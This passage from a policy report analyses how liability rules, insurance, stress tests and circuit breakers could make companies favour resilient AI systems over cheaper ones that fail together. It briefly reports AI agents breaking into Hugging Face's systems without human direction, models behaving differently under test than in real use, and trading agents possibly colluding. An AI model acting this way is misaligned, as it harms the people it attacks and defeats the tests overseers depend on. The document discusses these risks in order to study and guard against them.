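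Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. But in this example, anything above $30 million would make the hedged system cheaper. A more serious problem is that some disasters come with few warnings. If the small accidents were as rare as the large one, taking everything the company owns after each of them would raise its expected cost no higher than the $10 million it saves.

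Compulsory insurance can put more money at stake than the company has. If the law requires $5 billion of cover and the insurer knows which system the company uses, the lean system adds about $50 million to the yearly premium. But if the insurer can't tell the systems apart, it must charge the same premium for both. The company then keeps the whole $10 million saving and no longer risks its own assets, so insurance makes the lean system more attractive.

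| Rule | Expected yearly cost to the company of choosing the lean system | Cheaper system for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with a 40 percent chance of proof | $2 million | Lean |
| Strict liability | $5 million | Lean |
| Strict liability, plus $450 million in punitive damages for each small accident | $52 million | Hedged |
| Compulsory insurance, with premiums that reflect the risk | $50 million | Hedged |
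| Compulsory insurance, with the same premium for both systems | Nothing | Lean |

The table assumes that the company starts each year with $500 million, and it leaves out timing, which matters for selection. Liability costs the company nothing until an accident, and a company with the lean system has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without the large one. During those years it can undercut its hedged rivals. An insurance premium replaces the rare loss with a yearly payment. If the premium reflects the risk, a company with the lean system falls $40 million further behind each year, and competition can remove such systems before a disaster happens.

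In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil cautions that even well-designed liability is not an effective way to get companies to produce public goods, such as safety research that their competitors can also use.

### The law in December 2026

European law is moving closer to strict liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help investors whose trading agent lost their savings. Its effect may be small, since the original 1985 directive led to few successful claims, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think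 tank CSIS. Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI systems, sponsored the report.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, as Tech Policy Press reported. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

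The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly rely on ordinary state law. States have been adopting other AI rules. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) counts 280 AI bills adopted in 2026 by late October, compared with 227 in all of 2025. President Trump ordered challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to bring them.

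California chose disclosure over liability in its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the law caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In the chemical example, a penalty of that size would add only $10,000 a year to the company's expected costs, though the neighbors could still sue.

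To reward companies that let outsiders check their AI systems, Connecticut may license up to five private organizations as verifiers from July 2027. Their approval will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further by having courts presume that a company is not liable for the kinds of harm a verifier had checked for, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or concealment. Such protection would reward hedged systems only if verifiers test for rare failures. If they test only ordinary performance, it would add to the lean system's cost advantage.

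Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as securities issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months.

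Contracts let developers pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI covers some copyright claims. If the chemical company paid $2 million a year for its system, it could recover at most $2 million after the accident. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products but still allow them for software. The neighbors never signed the contract, so they could try to sue the developer directly. This could matter because a developer that has raised tens of billions of dollars can pay a $5 billion judgment that would bankrupt most of its customers.

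### What an insurer can reward

An insurer that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to find out which system the company uses. It can offer a lower premium for the hedged system, send auditors to test how the system behaves near its limits, and make spare capacity a condition of the policy. It can also exclude losses that occur after the company switches off a safeguard.

Insurance can make AI companies bear the costs they impose only if somebody would otherwise have to pay. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to insure against other people's losses. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticize the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear these costs.

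Some insurers already sell policies of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. To qualify, an agent must meet the company's own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check it every quarter. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the model does worse. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers errors and underperformance for up to $25 million.

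These policies are far too small for a disaster like the one in the example. A $50 million policy would cover 1 percent of the damage, and a fair premium for the extra risk would be about $500,000 a year, much less than the $10 million saving. The policies may also favor hedging against the wrong risks, since a purchasing agent could pass every quarterly accuracy test and still have no second supplier.

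Even the largest developers have found little insurance coverage. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

### When all the claims arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. Claims average $10 million a year. If the firms' losses are independent, claims exceed $21 million in fewer than one year in 1,000, so the insurer needs a reserve of only about $11 million beyond its expected claims. If all the firms use the same base model and always fail together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion, so it needs a reserve of $990 million beyond its expected claims.

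Reserves are expensive because investors want to be paid for putting their money at risk. If investors require an extra 5 percent a year, the premium is about $10,550 per firm when losses are independent and $59,500 when all firms suffer losses at once, even though each firm's chance of a loss is the same in both cases.

In principle, an insurer could use this difference to reward variety. A firm whose agent fails independently of the others adds very little to the reserve the insurer needs, so the insurer could charge it little more than $10,000. This would give firms a reason to avoid the most popular base model, but switching vendors alone wouldn't earn the discount, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

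Insurers can be lean too. One that ignores the shared risk could charge $10,550, take customers from a careful competitor, and have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. Regulators make insurers hold reserves to prevent this, but can't set the right amount if nobody knows how many customers depend on one model.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of these threats, they consider only dependence on a few base models a new kind of insurance problem. None of the products covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one model fails.

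They rank six possible remedies by how soon each might appear. Some developers already promise to cover certain claims, and customers can already arrange a second model. Mutual insurance pools might come next, followed by reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and finally a government guarantee. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, would need a clear trigger. An outage at a model's developer is easy to observe, but it may have little to do with how much insured customers lose.

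In the nearer term, Leung and colleagues expect insurers to limit or exclude claims that stem from one developer's failure. That would protect the insurers, but premiums would then no longer reflect the shared risk that can give hedged lineages their advantage.

### Silent cover and exclusions

Many businesses already have some insurance for AI without having asked for it, because older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. This is known as silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC with coauthors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* mentions industry figures who call the warnings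 overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Silent cover works like the last row of the table. The insurer never asks about AI, so a customer with a lean agent pays no more than one with a hedged agent.

Insurers have started to remove this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or trained model that can create content or responses (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Verisk confirmed in July that it was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

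It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) notes that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, but not all have put them into effect. AIG, for example, filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests by April, according to reporting cited by CSIS. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force. None of these figures gives the share of businesses with an exclusion in their policy.

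The wording of AI exclusions can be extremely broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover just because someone suing it alleged that AI was used. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer added that when AI is only a new form of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but the difficulty is real. For example, if an AI system recommends a temperature and a tired operator types it in wrongly, the insurer and the customer could spend years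 arguing over whether the resulting explosion arose out of AI.

Broad exclusions also do little to reward hedging. They end the hidden subsidy for lean agents, but they apply equally to both of the chemical company's systems. The company is then liable without insurance and can lose at most its own $500 million, and its neighbors have no insurer to collect from.

Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, predicts that insurers will combine exclusions with separate AI policies, prices that vary by customer, and perhaps certification standards (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Hedged systems would benefit if the prices and standards took account of rare losses.

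Even the older policies may not cover new kinds of accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person directing the attack. Most cyber policies cover only attacks that involve an unauthorized person or malicious code from a human attacker, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, so it is unclear whether a victim of such an attack could collect.

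### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

Insurers often compare AI with cyberattacks, which they first excluded from ordinary policies and then covered in separate ones. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that AI insurance will grow the same way, and that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". It notes that cyber insurance has become a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

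However, an insurance market can grow without reducing the risk it covers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers had little data, and the attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaires that missed important technical details. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often didn't earn a discount. Lawyers sent by insurers to investigate attacks sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had failed, in case the information came up in a lawsuit.

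Competition helped keep the checks weak, because an insurer that asked intrusive questions risked losing the customer to one that didn't. The same pressure exists now, since cyber insurance prices fell worldwide for 13 quarters in a row through the third quarter of 2026, according to Marsh. But insurers can become stricter after a shock. A specialist quoted by Claims Journal said that many had "tapped their brakes" after the attack on Hugging Face.

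Cyber insurance does seem to have spread some precautions. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. That precaution is cheap and easy for an insurer to ask for. A reserve against a rare failure of an AI agent is harder to inspect and may cost much more, so the skeptics' evidence seems more relevant than this example to lean and hedged agents.

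### What nuclear liability adds

Nuclear power is a closer match for rare disasters. Private insurers would not cover the full risk of an accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant operator now carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both layers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model.

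In the chemical example, suppose 20 companies agree to share any damage above the first $500 million. After the accident, each owes $225 million of the remaining $4.5 billion. If the company with the lean system can find the extra money, its expected cost is now $7.25 million, which is still less than it saves. But its choice adds about $43 million a year to the other 19 companies' combined expected costs, so they have a strong reason to inspect it and make it switch. This arrangement could reduce risk even when no single company has enough to lose to make it switch on its own.

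US nuclear operators inspect each other through an organization they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and their mutual insurer takes the organization's ratings into account. However, the government also regulates the plants closely, so we can't tell from their safety record how much insurance contributed.

CSIS notes that AI would be harder to cover this way. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses can use one base model. A pool of the few companies that develop such models would be easier to run than a pool of all their customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests such a pool of developers for catastrophic risks. CSIS reports that the scheme would have about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

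Government guarantees can also weaken the incentive to be careful. The AIUC report cites evidence that the US guarantee for terrorism insurance has done so, which is one reason CSIS prefers a design in which the industry pays first.

### Signs that premiums are changing choices

A researcher could test whether insurance rewards hedging before any disaster happens, by asking several insurers for quotes on two purchasing agents that perform equally well in ordinary years, only one of which keeps a second supplier. If the quotes are the same, the insurers are not rewarding the hedge. If they differ by less than the second supplier costs, most buyers will still choose the lean agent. For the chemical company, the difference would have to be more than $10 million a year.

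The next step would be to check whether buyers respond to higher premiums. If some insurers began to charge more for lean agents, the share of their customers using those agents should fall at renewal, and fall faster than among similar customers whose insurers had not changed their prices. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance or qualify for it.

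Incident records can show whether insurers are focusing on the right risks. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared AI insurance products with 3,054 publicly documented incidents between 2024 and 2026. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which had caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common kind of recent incident. Public records miss many failures, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

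Connecticut's pilot will provide another test, because the law requires the University of Connecticut to evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. The evaluators could record which base model each approved system uses and whether it keeps a reserve. They could then see whether approval leads companies to hedge or whether companies with lean systems receive the same legal protection.

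## Requiring stress tests and trading halts

An insurer can reward a hedged agent only after telling it apart from a lean one. A regulator can reveal the difference with a stress test, which puts a system through a simulated shock and imposes consequences on its owner if it does badly. An unprepared agent can then lose its place in the market even in a year without a real shock.

### How a test works

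To test the lean and hedged trading agents from the earlier calculations, the regulator first chooses scenarios, such as a 40 percent fall in stock prices or a false report in a news feed that every agent reads. Each agent then trades through the scenarios alone, at prices that its trades don't affect. At this stage, a shock might leave the lean lineage with 5 percent of its copies and the hedged lineage with 80 percent.

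Next, the agents go through the same scenarios together, because a rule that is harmless in one fund can be dangerous in many. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) gives the example of leveraged exchange-traded funds, whose automatic trades can deepen a fall, as recent swings in South Korean stocks suggested. Suppose a fund promises twice the market's daily return and holds $200 of stocks for every $100 of its investors' money. If the market falls 5 percent, the fund has $190 of stocks and $90 of investors' money, so it must sell $10 of stocks to restore the two-to-one ratio. A test of one fund would find nothing wrong, but if such funds hold a large part of the market, they all sell after the same fall and can push prices down further.

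The regulator then sets a pass mark, and competition tends to push developers to do just enough to meet it. Suppose a lineage must keep at least half of its copies in a shock. A lineage with 60 percent hedged copies and 40 percent lean ones just passes. It grows by 38 percent in a normal generation, compared with 30 percent if every copy hedged, so its developer has little reason to hedge more. With a 10 percent chance of a shock, this mix has a long-run growth rate of 0.221, which is about the best possible. But if the pass mark required only 20 percent of copies to survive, a lineage with just 20 percent hedged copies would pass. It would outgrow more careful rivals in normal generations, although its long-run rate is only 0.180.

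Failing the test also has to carry a penalty. A regulator could keep the agent off the market, limit how much money it manages, or make its owner hold more capital. Finally, the regulator has to repeat the test. The Bank of England recently changed its main bank stress test from every year to every two years. A developer that releases a model every quarter would release eight in that time, so tests of AI agents should be timed to releases rather than to the calendar.

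### What bank stress tests changed

In spring 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Regular tests followed, and the Federal Reserve could stop a bank that did badly from paying larger dividends. Over the next decade, the tested banks more than doubled their capital relative to their risky assets. New international rules also pushed them to do so, and the two effects are hard to separate. The pandemic didn't settle whether the capital was sufficient, because governments were supporting wages and guaranteeing loans.

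British pension investments are a clearer case of a required reserve that helped. In the fall of 2022, funds that pension schemes use to match their future payments had to sell government bonds into a falling market until the Bank of England intervened. Regulators then made the funds keep larger reserves. Bond prices fell sharply again after war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the funds stayed resilient and attributes this partly to the reserves. However, prices had fallen much faster in 2022.

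Stress tests can also move risk to lenders that aren't tested. The economist Kristle Cortés and coauthors found that the US banks most affected by stress tests cut small-business lending in riskier places, and that smaller banks filled the gap. Private investment funds have grown too. The Bank of England cites estimates that global private markets grew from about $3 trillion in 2008 to $18 trillion in 2025, and notes that they haven't been through an economic crisis at that size. Stress tests are only one possible reason for this growth. Similarly, if a regulator tested only the best-known AI developers, customers who wanted lean agents could buy them from developers that weren't tested.

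Banks can use good results to argue for smaller reserves. During the Bank of England's review of capital requirements, the banking industry argued that banks held more capital against some domestic risks than past losses justified, citing recent stress tests. The Bank has lowered its system-wide capital benchmark from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. It attributes this to changes in the banking system and warns that cutting the benchmark much further would endanger stability. Even a legally required reserve can come under pressure in quiet years, as CalPERS's crash protection did.

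### Preparing for the published scenario

Banks can prepare for a test without becoming much safer. Marcia Millon Cornett and coauthors found that tested US banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, but lost that relative gain in later quarters. A purchasing agent's owner could sign up a second supplier just before an inspection and drop it afterward.

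Even firms that prepare honestly can prepare for the wrong shock. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia ran short of funding. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank did not yet have to take the Federal Reserve's test, but that year's main scenario assumed falling rates, so it would have missed the bank's main weakness.

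Keeping the scenarios secret makes it harder for developers to prepare an agent for only those scenarios. Suppose ten kinds of shock are equally serious, and an agent can survive seven of them. If the regulator announces one of those seven in advance, the agent passes. If the regulator picks three of the ten at random after the developer has submitted the agent, it has only a 29 percent chance of surviving all three.

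In 2026, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority tested general insurers against a sequence of adverse events. According to the Bank of England, the exercise showed how much insurers depended on reinsurance and on support from their corporate groups. Both are hedges that could fail if many insurers needed them at once.

### One model for every bank

A regulator that judges every firm with one model also exposes them all to that model's errors. The US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to pass a stress test in the years before the government took them over in September 2008. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the test's model badly underpredicted defaults, partly because the regulator had not updated it with evidence from newer loans.

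A shared stress-test model can make firms more alike even if it is roughly right. Suppose two kinds of loan pay the same interest and would each lose 20 percent in a crash, but the regulator's model predicts a loss of only 10 percent on the second kind. A bank with $10 of capital can then pass the test with $50 of the first kind or $100 of the second. Every bank has a reason to choose the second, and in a crash each bank that does loses $20 and fails.

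Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found some evidence that banks that did poorly in the US stress tests changed their loan portfolios to look more like those of banks that had done well. Some of this convergence may be desirable, since the banks were presumably copying safer portfolios, but it also leaves them more exposed to the same mistake.

The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its models secret, partly to avoid what it called a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy its models instead of developing their own. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and invite comment on its scenarios each year. Outsiders could then find errors, such as the one in the loan example, but banks could also learn which errors to exploit. If each bank used its own model instead, it could choose one that makes it look safe. A regulator could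 instead use several models built by separate teams and judge each bank by its worst result.

### Rules for trading algorithms

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to test a trading algorithm outside the live market before using it, and to check that it keeps working in stressed conditions and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. Every year, firms must also test their systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. They must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

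Doubling the volume in a stress test mainly tests whether the computers can keep up. It doesn't show what happens if hundreds of firms' algorithms react to the same news. A kill switch leaves the firm owning whatever the algorithm has already bought.

The US market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The controls can stop a malfunctioning program, but they don't prevent many programs from selling at once when each works correctly and stays within its limits.

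EU rules come closer to addressing the problem of missing buyers. A firm that uses algorithms to make markets must commit to offering prices to buy and sell for part of the trading day. But the rules suspend this duty in exceptional circumstances, including some periods of extreme volatility, when other traders may need those offers most.

### Whether halts calm selling or speed it up

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to check the news and find money to buy. In the United States, if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close, all stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes. If it falls 20 percent, trading ends for the day.

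The 7 percent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Their finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody can observe the same days without halts. The S&P 500 still closed 12 percent down on one of those four days.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a full closure after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

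A halt can speed up selling because traders want to get out before it starts. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a halt and expects prices to be 5 percent lower when trading resumes. Waiting has an expected cost of 2 percent, so the trader will sell immediately if selling costs less. Each such sale makes the halt more likely. In a model by Hui Chen and coauthors, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it. China's two limits were so close together that anyone still holding stocks after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

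Halting only some securities can cause other problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders had trouble valuing funds that held halted stocks, and some funds' prices fell much further than the value of their holdings.

A trading halt would probably help most when AI agents are selling because of a mistake that people can correct in a few minutes, such as a false report. It would help much less if the agents' owners needed cash, because they would still need it afterward. Agents that can calculate how close a halt is may also rush to sell sooner than people would.

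### What the Bank of England has done about AI agents

Members of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was analyzing a range of AI scenarios to inform its stress tests and adding some to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents might herd into the same trades. The letter did not promise a separate AI stress test. Bruce reported for Reuters that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased to see the Bank "grasping the nettle to some extent".

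The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had met a few days earlier. It found little evidence that firms were letting advanced AI make core decisions such as trades or loans, partly because firms considered the AI too unpredictable. But the committee expected this to change and worried that firms would ignore harm to others when deciding whether to use AI agents. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and financial markets.

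Ordinary testing could speed up the change. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that firms may rely on AI more directly for trading if it starts to beat older models in test environments. Test environments without shocks would favor lean agents, as would training without shocks.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the financial firms that answered in full, 46 percent used agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. Regulators therefore still have some time to design tests before firms depend on broadly autonomous agents.

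Two of the precautions Breeden (2026) raised in June in *Agents of change* would affect all traders. One is market-wide limits or kill switches for crashes caused by faulty AI models. The other is building public goals into agents' objectives, for example by penalizing an agent for the damage its sales do to the market. An agent with that penalty would sometimes hold falling stocks while its rivals sold, so competition could drive it out unless every agent had to follow the same rule.

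The Bank is studying these questions in Project Logos, with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that compares portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow simple rules. According to the *Project Logos* poster, the project will also study stress and test ways to change the agents' behavior. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not announced results. BIS's description doesn't mention any copying of successful managers, so the project, like most of the earlier experiments, may not show which managers competition would favor.

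The Bank can also test many firms together through its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which firms report how they would respond to a shock, learn how the others responded, and respond again. Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reported that the first such exercise found the market for sterling corporate bonds could suffer "a jump to illiquidity". The second, on private markets, should finish in 2027. The Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for the third but hasn't decided, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

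By November, concern had grown. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee said that firms should test whether agents follow their intended objectives instead of assuming they do, and that agents could together destabilize markets even if each did what its owner intended.

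### What frontier AI laws require

Outside finance, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stress test. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail or misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks to society they find. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results. New York passed a similar law that December.

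These laws leave much of the choice of tests and pass marks to developers. They focus more on what a model could do, such as help someone build a weapon, than on whether thousands of its copies would fail together. None of them requires developers to run many companies' agents through the same shock or to check whether the agents keep reserves.

### When a system behaves differently in a test

Breeden also cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. If so, a model could pass a stress test and still act like a lean agent afterward. Similarly, much simpler software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

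Regulators can likewise make tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. But those records contain few shocks, so they can't confirm how the agent would behave in one. It is safer to require some protections that don't depend on the agent's behavior. Cash in a separate account, a signed contract with a second supplier, or a trading limit that the agent can't change will remain in place if the agent acts differently in a crisis.

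### A checklist for a useful test

- Announce the kinds of damage that systems must withstand, but choose the specific events after developers have submitted their systems.
- Include events that are missing from the training data, and events in which normally unrelated things go wrong together.
- Test each agent alone, then with many copies of itself, and then with rival agents in proportion to their real use.
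- Measure the worst joint losses and the damage to others as well as each agent's own results.
- Score the results with several models built by separate teams, and replace some of the models regularly.
- Check reserves on unannounced dates, and make sure that many firms aren't counting on the same backup.
- Make the consequences grow with the size of the shortfall, so that developers have less reason to aim just above a single pass mark.
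- Cover every company whose agents could cause similar damage, including small companies and those that run freely available models.
- Repeat the test after every major update, and compare the results with how the agent behaves in real use.
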